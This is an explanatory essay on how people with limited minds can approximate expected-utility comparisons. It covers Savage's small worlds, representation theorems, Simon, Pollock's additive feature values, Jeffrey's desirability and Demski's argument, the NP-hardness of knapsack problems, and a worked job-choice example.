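# How people with limited minds can approximate expected-utility comparisons of states of the world

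## What would it take to compare states of the world exactly?

Expected utility theory gives a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. For each option, a person multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability under that option and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest total. Economists have used the theory both to predict people's choices and to advise them. Anyone can follow the rule on paper when there are two or three possible results. But a choice of job, medical treatment or home can turn out in far more ways than a person can list. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and philosophers have been working out what someone with an ordinary mind could do instead.

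### The rule and its parts

An option is anything the person can choose. An outcome is one way things may turn out after the choice. A state of the world is a description of how things turn out that is complete in every respect that matters to the person. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an outcome is, and many decision theorists take it to measure the person's own confidence. Utility is a number that expresses how much the person values an outcome, on a scale where the sizes of differences are meaningful. Utility is different from money. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, retells Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century example of a pauper who holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper could reasonably sell it for 9,000, because the first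 few thousand ducats would change his life more than the rest.

The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o supposing the person chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should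 leave it. The calculation therefore requires a cardinal scale, which gives the sizes of the differences between outcomes, and not just an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

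Exact comparison becomes harder in a larger case. Ruth, a surveyor, has job offers in Leeds and Cardiff. She cares about whether each of ten conditions will hold: the pay covers a mortgage, the climate suits her, the work is pleasant, the post carries prestige, the manager is fair, the commute is short, the contract is secure, promotion is likely, she can see her family often, and her partner finds work nearby. A complete set of yes-or-no answers is a state of the world, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Either offer could lead to any of them, but the offers differ in how likely they make each one.

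An exact comparison ranks the offers by their true expected utilities with nothing left out. Ruth would need 1,024 utilities and, for each offer, 1,024 probabilities. If she could settle each of those 3,072 numbers in ten seconds she would be done in eight and a half hours, which is unpleasant but possible. With twenty features instead of ten, the same pace would take her about a year without sleep. (Whether a mind can store such values without listing them, and whether a merely approximate answer is any easier to compute, are separate problems.)

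### How much of the world has to go in

Ruth's ten features already leave out a great deal, including interest rates, her health and the fortunes of the two firms. Savage, in a book first published in 1954, called a problem simplified in this way for one decision a "small world", and the version that keeps every relevant distinction the "grand world". In his example, a dozen eggs, each rotten or sound, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can work with two. The state "the brown egg is rotten" in this smaller world combines 2,048 states of the larger one. A small world ignores some distinctions between possibilities without excluding any of the possibilities.

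Savage also used "state" more narrowly than the job example does. His states cover whatever the person is uncertain about, and he used a separate word, "consequence", for what then happens to the person. Each state must specify how every available option would turn out. For Ruth, that means each state contains twenty answers, ten per job, which makes 1,048,576 possible states. The probabilities of all the states in which the Leeds job leads to a given list of ten answers add up to P(o | Leeds) in the formula, so both ways of counting states give the same expected utility.

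In the grand world, a person makes a single decision about how to live, which settles now what to do in every contingency. Savage took this as the ideal behind his theory but thought the task "utterly ridiculous". He wrote that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

We can't easily state the theory for small worlds alone and forget the grand world, because the outcomes of a small world still contain uncertainty. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each choice seems to have a sure result, but in the grand world each result is another gamble. The convertible is fragile and will be worth buying only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. If someone in the family falls ill, he will wish he had the cash, and if prices soar, he will be glad he spent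 it. Similarly, when Ruth assigns a utility to "pay covers a mortgage, family close by, and so on", she has already averaged over interest rates and her parents' health without examining that step.

Savage showed that, because of this hidden averaging, a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones thinks the holiday as likely as not, and that the convertible is worth 20 to him if the holiday happens and 5 if it doesn't, so 12.5 on average. A promise of the car on condition that the holiday happens is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 to him. A raffle ticket for the same car, with a draw unrelated to his plans, is also worth 10 if its chance of winning is 0.8, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. An observer who treats "gets the convertible" as a prize of fixed value will see Jones swap one for the other and conclude that he thinks the holiday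 80 percent likely, when he thinks it 50 percent likely. Only outcomes with no uncertainty left in them avoid this error, so the theory, taken strictly, requires the grand world. Savage doubted that people would often make this error, but he could not find a usable test for it that did not rely on the grand world, and he called this "to say the least, ground for caution".

Economists disagree about how seriously to take the restriction. Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage confined his theory to small worlds, and complains that Savage's modern followers apply it everywhere. Binmore thinks the axioms are reasonable only for someone who has already revised their snap judgments until they are consistent with one another, which requires being able to examine every contingency in advance. Savage's text seems somewhat less strict. He thought planning for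 everything was preposterous if carried to extremes, but he kept it as the subject of the theory and left the selection of small worlds to "judgment and experience". On either reading, someone has to choose a small world before calculating expected utilities, and the axioms contain no rule for choosing it.

### Consistent preferences and the numbers behind them

A person with sensible preferences might be able to skip the sums. Representation theorems make this idea precise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved an influential one in 1944 about preferences among lotteries, which are options that give stated prizes with stated probabilities. If a person can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them, has no circular preferences, and meets a couple of other consistency conditions, then there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly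 when its expected utility is higher. An observer can work out the utilities from the person's choices. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of any other outcome is the probability p that makes the person indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Savage's theorem also derives the probabilities from preferences. One of his axioms comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without waiting for the result.

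The theorem doesn't show that anyone calculates expected utilities. It shows that a consistent person chooses, in Binmore's phrase, "as though" maximizing expected utility, whatever mental process produces the choices. The numbers may not even describe anything in the person's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have objected that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, in which the person has degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and does not maximize expected utility. A further argument is needed to show that the expected-utility description is the true one.

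The theorems are also hard to use in practice, because they derive utilities from a complete set of preferences, and Ruth does not yet know which job she prefers. Savage's theorem requires preferences even over imaginary acts that bring about some wonderful outcome in every possible state, including states in which a meteor has killed everyone. An undecided person can still use the theory in a more modest way. Savage said that he used his axioms mainly to check his own decisions for consistency and, where possible, "to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones".

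### A standard and a procedure

Expected utility can be a standard for scoring a choice, however the person arrived at it, or a procedure the person follows to make the choice. Confusing the two causes a good deal of misunderstanding. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, argues that expected utility is only a standard. Suppose someone can turn left, turn right, or stop to calculate which is better and then turn. Calculating takes time and can only end in a left or right turn, so the person does better by immediately taking whichever turn is in fact better. A perfect maximizer of expected utility would therefore never calculate an expected utility.

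The argument is sound for the theory's idealized person, who already knows everything that follows from what they believe. Savage noted that such a person would be sure of every digit of π. Real people learn things by calculating, so for them the calculation may be worth doing. They can also sometimes meet the standard by other means. *Bounded Rationality*, an earlier version of a chapter from the same textbook, borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A fielder who moves to keep the angle to a flying ball within a certain range will end up where it lands, without computing its path.

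In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued for studying the procedure of choice. He noted that the expected-value rule requires a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values and a probability for each outcome, and that it leaves out consequences nobody foresaw. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in choices of any complexity. His own evidence was thin, since it came from introspection and everyday observation, and he granted that the unconscious mind might calculate better than the conscious one.

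Simon's chess figures are more persuasive. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried a method that looks only for moves leading to clearly winning positions, and in each of two test positions he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations. Good players don't work through every variation, and Simon thought it worth finding out what they do instead.

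Simon also considered a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. He thought people facing such a choice generally lack a set of weights that would turn those values into one number. If he was right, Ruth has a more basic problem than the length of the sum, because there may be no fact yet about some of the numbers that go into it.

Two decades later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon gave the two ideas separate names. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it comes out of appropriate deliberation. Which diet meets a given list of nutritional requirements most cheaply is a question of substantive rationality, with one correct answer, whoever finds it. There is also a shortest route for a salesman through many cities, but checking every route quickly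 becomes impractical as the number of cities grows, so a useful theory of that problem is about how to find good routes.

Simon still saw a use for the standard. He wrote in the 1955 paper that calling one procedure more rational than another usually requires building a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. Expected utility is a natural candidate for that criterion.

### What counts as a good approximation

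"Approximate" has at least three meanings here, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. It can mean estimating expected utility closely, ranking the options correctly, or choosing with small loss, where loss is the expected utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen.

Suppose the Leeds job is truly worth 70 to Ruth and the Cardiff job 60, and she could estimate these values in two ways.

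| | Leeds | Cardiff | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected utility | 70 | 60 | Leeds | 0 |
| Crude estimate | 40 | 35 | Leeds | 0 |
| Careful estimate | 64 | 66 | Cardiff | 10 |

Her choice depends on the error in the difference between the two estimates. The crude estimates are off by 30 and 25, but in the same direction, so most of the error cancels and she picks the right job. The careful estimates are off by only 6 each, but in opposite directions, so the difference is off by 12. This is more than the true gap of 10, so she picks the wrong job.

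Accurate estimates still limit how much a wrong choice can lose. If no estimate is off by more than e, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best option. At worst, the chosen option is e worse than estimated and the best option is e better than estimated, and the chosen option's estimate was at least as high. In the table, e is 6 for the careful method, so the loss could have reached 12. But a small loss doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, as the crude method illustrates.

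A wrong ranking can also lead to little or no loss. If Ruth had a third offer, from Hull, truly worth 58, and ranked the jobs Leeds, Hull, Cardiff, her ranking would be wrong but she would lose nothing, because she would still choose Leeds. If Cardiff were worth 69.5 instead of 60, she would lose half a unit by mixing up the top two, which she might never notice. Which meaning matters depends on what she wants the answer for. If she is accepting an offer today, she only needs to keep the loss small. If offers may be withdrawn, she needs the order. If she means to ask Cardiff for a pay rise that would make up the gap, she needs to know the size of the gap.

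A loss in utility has to be compared with another difference in utility, such as the average loss from choosing by coin toss, which is 5 for the two original offers. Saying that Cardiff is "86 percent as good" as Leeds is meaningless because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every utility would make Cardiff more than 99 percent as good, though nothing about the jobs would have changed.

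A mistake about the value of a state matters less when the state is improbable. Savage gives an example from statistics, where statisticians commonly let the penalty for a wrong estimate grow with the square of the error. This is absurd for enormous errors, since the penalty would grow without limit, but such errors are so improbable that the misjudgment is negligible compared with the simplicity gained. If Ruth misjudges by 20 units a state that has one chance in a thousand, the expected utility shifts by 0.02. But misjudging a rare state can still matter when its stakes are very large. If she misjudges it by 20,000 units, the expected utility shifts by 20, which is twice the gap between her two offers.

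### Limits of capacity and differences in value

Calling a choice a loss assumes that the utilities in the formula are the person's own. Someone may depart from the formula because of a capacity limit, which is a shortage of time, memory, attention or precision. If the shortage were relieved, they would choose better by their own standards. They may also depart from it because of a different valuation, which means they value things differently than the formula does and would still depart from it if they had no such shortage.

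*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a very clear example of a capacity limit. Someone offers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most adults accept, and it is easy to say aloud, yet almost everyone will fail. Nobody would infer that they didn't want the money. Given a calculator and ten minutes, they would find the factors and take it.

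Savage imagined the opposite case, in which a man says that he seldom makes mistakes in logic but flouts Savage's axioms because they offend his taste, and that he would rather follow his taste than somebody's theory. Savage admitted that he could not really refute this and could offer only his own experience. When he caught himself preferring one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on inspection he found that he no longer held at least one of the three preferences.

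The economist Maurice Allais publicly presented Savage with a pair of choices between gambles. Many people answer them in a way that no assignment of utilities to the money prizes can support, and so did Savage. According to Binmore, he revised his answers once the inconsistency had been pointed out. By the definitions above, his first answers look like the result of a capacity limit, since he changed them after a little more thought and endorsed the correction. But Savage had more reason than most to want his choices to agree with the theory. Someone who had the same inconsistency explained to them, thought about it for as long as they liked and kept their original answers would be showing a different valuation, which help with the arithmetic would not change.

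## How can a mind hold values for more situations than it could ever list?

With enough patience, Ruth could write down a utility for each of her 1,024 states. But people also have views about meals, friendships and holidays, and they can often say which of two situations they would prefer without having thought about either before. They must therefore be able to derive far more values than they store. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock used this fact to work out what form the stored values could take.

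### Why a list won't fit

Pollock starts with the physical universe, which contains an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. If each could be in just 16 conditions, the number of possible states of the universe would have more digits than there are particles. Most of those differences matter to nobody, so Pollock supposes that 300 yes-or-no variables cover everything relevant to a person's decisions, though he thinks the real number is much larger. That still leaves 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no brain could hold a plan that assigned an action to each of them.

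Economists often treat preferences as basic, because people can tell by introspection that they prefer one thing to another but can't tell how many units of utility either is worth. The representation theorems show that a consistent ranking, if it includes enough gambles, fixes a cardinal utility scale. Pollock accepts the theorems but asks whether a mind could store the ranking and work out utilities from it when it needs them.

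The ranking would have to cover partial descriptions as well as complete states, since people have preferences about living near their family with everything else left open. Pollock first tries to shrink the ranking by leaving out whatever the person is indifferent to, but this hardly helps. Someone who values living near her family also values living near her family in a town with a green bus station, so nearly every irrelevant detail still appears in the ranking, combined with a relevant one. He then drops the descriptions with irrelevant details too and gives each the same rank as its shorter version, which leaves only combinations of features that matter.

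There are still too many partial descriptions to list. Pollock thinks that at least 150 simple features matter to a human being. A partial description can include a feature, include its absence, or leave it open, so n yes-or-no features have 3ⁿ consistent descriptions (counting the empty one). For 150 features, that is about 4 × 10⁷¹. Pollock gets 2³⁰⁰ because he also counts contradictory descriptions, in which the same feature is both present and absent. He concludes that the ranking would have more entries than the universe has particles, which is false if only consistent descriptions are counted.

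The conclusion about brains still holds by a wide margin, though. Pollock cites an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that human memory holds around 10⁹ bits. There are 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, complete states, not counting partial descriptions. Even 30 features have about 2 × 10¹⁴ partial descriptions.

### Features and exceptions

Pollock proposes that people store a number for each simple feature and add the numbers up. The sum is a default. When a person knows that two features together are worth more or less than their sum, they store the value of the combination as an exception, which overrides the sum. In Pollock's example, a playful friend offers you vanilla ice cream on condition that you eat a dill pickle first. The ice cream is worth much less to you after the pickle than it would be alone.

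Suppose, with invented numbers, that ice cream is worth 10 to you and a pickle 2. Adding gives 12, but you have stored 3 for ice cream straight after a pickle, so you use 3. If you will also have company, which is worth 5 whatever you eat, the total is 8. Exceptions can overlap. Suppose you have also stored 14 for ice cream with hot fudge, and you are now considering that straight after a pickle. Both exceptions include the ice cream, so adding 3 and 14 would count it twice, and Pollock subtracts its value once: 3 + 14 − 10 = 7. For larger overlaps he alternates between subtracting and adding, as you would to find the area of floor under several overlapping rugs. If 7 is also wrong, perhaps because the fudge hides the taste of the pickle, you store another exception.

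With enough exceptions, this method can reproduce any set of values, but it saves space only if the exceptions are rare. Pollock expects 150 features to need roughly 300 entries. He considers storing that many trivial and storing the ranking impossible.

If each feature adds a fixed amount to a job's value, Ruth needs to store 11 numbers, one for each of her ten features and a constant for a job with none of them. If every pair of features also interacts, she needs another 45, or 56 in total.

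| Yes-or-no features | One value per complete state | A constant and one value per feature | The same, with every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 |
| 150 | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 151 | 11,326 |

The numbers have to be cardinal. Suppose Ruth knows only that she ranks pay above family, family above a short commute, and a short commute above prestige. She has to choose between a job with good pay and prestige and a job near her family with a short commute. If the four features are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1, the first job wins by 11 to 7. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second wins by 17 to 11. Both sets of numbers fit her ranking, so the ranking alone can't settle the choice.

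For this reason, Pollock's *Thinking about Acting* (2006) calls it "computationally impossible" for values to rest on preferences. His argument shows something slightly weaker, that nobody can store the preferences as a list. A person could also order every state by comparing the most important feature first and using the next one to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. This takes a short list of features and no numbers. But it doesn't measure how much better one state is than another, so there are no differences to multiply by probabilities, and Ruth would have to give up all nine of her other features for the first one.

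In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), Hitchcock raises the obvious objection that people don't find numbers when they consult their likings. Pollock replies that people can handle quantities without numbers. Most of us can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and can sketch a shape whose area is roughly the average of the areas of three irregular shapes. He suggests that people hold values in the same form, and that a fast automatic process can "mush" the values and probabilities of several outcomes together into something like an expected value. Hitchcock finds it plausible that people have a quantitative feel for how much they like a situation. I can tell that I like one meal much more than another, for instance, and "much more" would make no sense on a scale that only ranked the meals. Pollock's claim that people can average values as well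 as they average areas is stronger, and he supports it only by analogy.

### When adding gives the right answer

In the 1960s the mathematician Peter Fishburn worked out when a sum of feature values exactly reproduces someone's utilities. The person's preferences between lotteries must depend only on the probability of each feature separately, not on how likely features are to occur together. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made this condition a standard part of decision analysis.

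Ruth can test it on two features at a time. Imagine two jobs that are alike except for a coin toss. At the first job, the toss decides whether she gets both frequent visits to her family and work for her partner, or neither. At the second, it decides which one of the two she gets. Each feature has an even chance at both jobs, so if the two features simply add, she will be indifferent. If she prefers the second job, because either feature would be enough to make the move bearable, then the sum overstates the value of having both. If she prefers the first, the sum understates it. The size of the interaction is

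U(both) − U(family only) − U(partner's work only) + U(neither)

and the sum is exact only when this is zero for every such pair, whatever the other features are.

Interactions don't always require a long list of exceptions. Keeney and Raiffa also studied a weaker condition, under which a person's preferences between lotteries over any group of features stay the same however the remaining features turn out. The features may then all interact, but one additional number controls every interaction, so Ruth would need 12 numbers instead of 11. (The economist Modibo Camara has a theorem on a related question, which is how separable utilities must be for choice to stay computationally manageable.)

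If interactions are common and Ruth ignores them, the errors can add up quickly. Suppose she learned what each feature is worth when added alone to a job with none of the others, but any two features are worth 1 unit more together than separately. Ten features form 45 pairs, so she would undervalue a job with all ten by 45 units, more than four times the 10-unit gap between her offers. With twenty features, she could be off by 190 units. If some pairs were instead worth less together than separately, the errors would partly cancel.

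She would do better to learn what each feature adds on average, across jobs where each of the other features has a 50% chance of being present. These averages include much of the bonus for combinations. With the best constant added to their sum, the largest error in any of the 1,024 states falls from 45 to 11.25, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 1.7. But comparing a job that has five of the features with one that has all ten would still be off by 12.5, which is enough to reverse a choice.

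Pollock gives a reason to presume that values add. Causes usually keep working when something is added to the situation, so if a fair manager makes Ruth's days pleasant in one office, she can expect the same in an office with a shorter commute until she learns otherwise. This is a good reason to start from the sum, but it doesn't show that exceptions are rare. For example, Ruth's pay and her partner's pay relieve the same money worries, so each is probably worth less when she has the other. Pollock also argues that if the sum were not normally right, people would have to store a value for every combination, which they can't. But people's values might interact in many ways that they mostly fail to store, leading them to misjudge those combinations.

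### Where the stored values come from

The designer of an artificial agent could type in its numerical values, but Pollock doubts that this would work for an agent that has to cope with the whole world. People can't start with all their values in place, because nobody can value democracy before having the concept of democracy, and people acquire that concept only by learning a good deal about the world. They must acquire the value as they learn.

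Pollock distinguishes two kinds of liking. A feature liking is a liking for a kind of situation, such as eating Greek food. A state liking (called "situation-liking" in the earlier paper) is a feeling of how much one likes one's current situation. It comes in degrees and need not be about anything in particular. Pollock imagines a woman who longs to travel abroad and eventually can afford to. She never enjoys her trips, but for some years she sincerely tells anyone who asks that she likes foreign travel. She has the feature liking, but traveling doesn't increase her state liking. Pollock thinks she should stop valuing travel once she notices this.

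State liking is therefore supposed to train feature liking. The value to store for a feature F is

EV(F) = the average, over occasions when F occurs, of the total change in state liking that F causes

where the total adds up the change for as long as it lasts. Hunger, pain and fatigue affect state liking without any beliefs. Through conditioning, beliefs connected with them come to affect it as well, and a long chain of such connections eventually reaches things like democracy. Pollock admits that this mechanism is crude. According to Hitchcock, who discusses a 1995 version of the theory, feature likings are a shortcut. An agent with unlimited time could reason out which features cause it to like its situation, but a real one has to act first.

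Feature likings also make plans easier to evaluate, because a person only has to consider what a plan would change. Someone deciding whether to make a sandwich imagines the walk to the kitchen, the small effort of making it, the taste and the end of their hunger. They ignore everything else, since it would be the same either way.

The traveller's mistake looks like a capacity limit, because she would correct it by her own standards if she paid more attention. But another traveller might know that she doesn't enjoy her trips and value them anyway, because she thinks it important to see how other people live. On Pollock's theory, this would also be an error, unless the trips improve her state liking in some other way. He does correct for false beliefs. Someone who wants to find a unified theory of physics gains nothing from a machine that makes them believe they have found it, because what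 matters is how much they would like their situation if they knew the truth. But the final test is still how a person feels about their own situation, and the second traveller could reasonably reject that test. The storage argument doesn't depend on it, since feature values can be added whatever their source.

In a review of *Thinking about Acting*, the philosopher Adam Morton finds Pollock's sketch of this learning plausible but notes that the learning must work better in some environments than in others. It probably works well for food, since people eat several times a day and soon find out whether they liked it. Learning how much to value a move to a new city is harder. Ruth may move four times in her life, and if her well-paid jobs have all had long commutes, she can't easily tell what the pay and the commute each contributed.

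Morton also worries about the effort involved. The value of an action depends on what else a person does, so Pollock has people evaluate plans rather than single actions. Morton observes that someone buying a paperback at an airport would apparently have to compare structured plans within an outline of a large part of their life. Reasoning that allows for one's own limits can be more complicated than reasoning that ignores them. Morton grants that Pollock tries to keep the computations manageable and leaves the overall plan of life vague. But people also make slips, and Morton suspects that routines that reduce computation tend to be harder to follow correctly. Pollock's rule for overlapping exceptions may be an example, since three of them can require a sum of seven terms, some positive and some negative.

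### Valuing a description without completing it

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different way to avoid listing states in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it. In this theory a person assigns values directly to propositions, such as "I take the Leeds job" or "it rains tomorrow", however much they leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a proposition p:

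Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are different ways for p to be true, exactly one of which must hold if p does, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p.

Suppose Ruth thinks that if she takes the Leeds job, her partner has a 0.7 chance of finding work nearby. She values the job at 76 with that work and 56 without it, so its desirability is 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 56 = 70. The 76 is itself an average over her health, interest rates and much else, but she doesn't have to break it down. If she does, the parts must average to 76. For example, frequent visits to her family might make it 80 and infrequent visits 72, with an even chance of each. The same rule implies that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" can't be better than both or worse than both. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay defending the theory, illustrates this with two museums. If someone with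 time for only one prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty, the prospect of visiting one or the other must rank between the two.

Jeffrey's theory also avoids the problem Savage found in small worlds, where an observer went wrong by treating Jones's convertible as a prize of fixed value. For Jeffrey, "Jones has the convertible" can have desirability 12.5 while "Jones has the convertible and gets the holiday" has 20. People also rank only propositions they can entertain and consider possible, whereas Savage's theorem requires them to rank impossible options too.

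In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that a rational agent needs no utility function over complete worlds. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have such a function even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. In the post's example, you can press a button on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that computed the utility of a complete world by searching its days for a press would run forever on the world where you never press.

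An agent that values propositions can calculate its expected utility without evaluating an infinite history. It needs only the probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates each day. Suppose it initially assigns probability ½ to never pressing, ¼ to pressing on the first day, ⅛ to pressing on the second, and so on. If ever pressing has utility 10 and never pressing has utility −10, the expected utility starts at 0. After three days without a press, the probability of ever pressing has fallen to 1/9 and the expected utility to about −7.8.

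In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that this works only because the probabilities in the example are so convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random before the first day, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. An algorithm can compute the probability of a press by any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs a theory covering preferences like these. Demski had argued in an earlier exchange that a theory of rational preference should not rule out preferences that some people may have.

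Chaitin's constant is a remote worry for people with finite lives. They more commonly face the difficulty of keeping the values of different propositions consistent, which Demski concedes can be very hard, especially when the probabilities are complicated. Demski prefers a weaker requirement that lets an agent revise its expectations in any way, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose. In the simple example, such an agent presses the button as long as it has any doubt about whether it would do so later. But if waiting brought some real benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever, believing each day that it would press it eventually.

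Jeffrey's theory doesn't by itself reduce the number of values a person has to hold. Ruth's 1,024 states can be grouped into 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions, or about 10³⁰⁸. If her values for them are coherent, they all follow from 1,024 utilities and 1,024 probabilities, which is the kind of list she was trying to avoid. Bolker's theorem requires even more, because it assumes that every proposition can be divided without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that even when there are infinitely many propositions to rank, the preferences don't determine a single probability function. Jeffrey's theory does let a person with a limited mind stop at a coarse description, as long as the value they give it is a fair average of the possibilities it leaves open.

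Storing Jeffrey's desirabilities for single features and adding them up as Pollock does can count the same benefit twice. Suppose that good pay is worth 10 to Ruth and prestige is worth nothing to her in itself. Prestigious posts have a 0.9 chance of paying well and other posts a 0.4 chance. Learning that a post is prestigious then raises its desirability by 5 compared with learning that it isn't, only because prestige is evidence of good pay. If Ruth already knows that the pay is good and adds 5 for prestige, she overvalues the job by 5. Pollock's definition avoids this by counting only the changes that a feature causes, but Ruth then has to know which features of her past jobs made her like them.

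## Does settling for an approximation make the calculation easy?

With eleven stored numbers, or 56 if every pair of features interacts, Ruth can value any complete description of a job in a minute or so. To compare options, she must also average over the states each might lead to, and when she has several decisions to make at once, she must search among their combinations. These tasks differ enormously in difficulty, and accepting an approximate answer helps much more with some than with others.

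### Valuing, averaging and searching

If Ruth's values add, averaging over states is almost as easy as valuing a single state. The expected utility of a job is the constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its probability, so ten multiplications replace 1,024. If pairs interact, she also needs the probability of both features occurring together for each of the 45 pairs. The arithmetic is still short, but finding the probabilities may take a long time.

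Searching can be much worse. Suppose Ruth can buy any combination of a car, a parking space, a railcard and a bicycle. After subtracting their prices, the car on its own is worth −3 to her, the parking space −2, the railcard 4 and the bicycle 3. The car and the parking space are worth 15 more together than separately, and the railcard and the bicycle 1 more. If she has the car, the railcard is worth 5 less and the bicycle 4 less.

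The railcard and the bicycle together come to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Adding the parking space would lower the total to 6, adding the car would lower it to −4, and giving up either item would leave her with 4 or 3, so no single change improves the bundle. The best of all sixteen bundles is the car and the parking space, which come to −3 − 2 + 15 = 10, but to reach it she has to reverse all four decisions at once.

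She can check sixteen bundles by hand. Forty items would take only 820 numbers to describe, but they form about 1.1 trillion bundles. A computer that checked a billion bundles a second would need 18 minutes for forty items and 38 million years for eighty.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. Other problems are intractable. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the best bundle when any pair of items may interact is NP-hard. The conjecture that NP-hard problems are intractable, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven, but 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018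 poll believed it.

### People packing knapsacks

In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that maximizing subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations, and that Savage's axioms are therefore implausible as a description of people. The axioms require a person to rank every available act, and the number of acts quickly becomes very large. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. They say that a person might need 102,247,563 comparisons for ten goods, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and someone who only wants the best bundle can find it with 1,023 comparisons by remembering the best one so far.

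Their better argument is that many economic decisions contain the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A person has to choose items with the largest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In their example, ten items have these values and weights, and the limit is 265:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
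| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The obvious rule is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight first. That selects items 1 to 5, worth 322, and nothing else fits. The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375. Someone who packs item 8 first and then follows the rule gets 362. Even someone who packs two of the best three items first and then follows the rule doesn't end up packing the third.

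One measure of how hard a case is is the number of items that someone must pack before this rule can find the best selection. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants had five minutes for each case of 10 to 12 items. A computer added up the values and weights for them, and they earned more the closer they came to the best selection. About 77% found the best selection in the easiest cases, where no items had to be packed first, but only about 7% did in cases where four items had to be. Participants did worse on the harder cases even though they put more effort into them.

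The results support the claim that people find a case harder when it needs more computation. But twelve items have at most 4,096 combinations, so a patient person could solve any case in the experiment with a pencil, and participants almost never used the full five minutes. The percentages also count only perfect answers. A participant who stopped at 362 failed, although that was 13 below the best possible total of 375.

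Bossaerts and colleagues argue that approximation is often no easier than exact solution. That is true of many problems, but not of the knapsack problem. One can pack items in order of value per unit of weight, or take only the most valuable item that fits, and the better of these two options is always worth at least half as much as the best selection. More elaborate methods can get as close to the best as desired in a manageable time.

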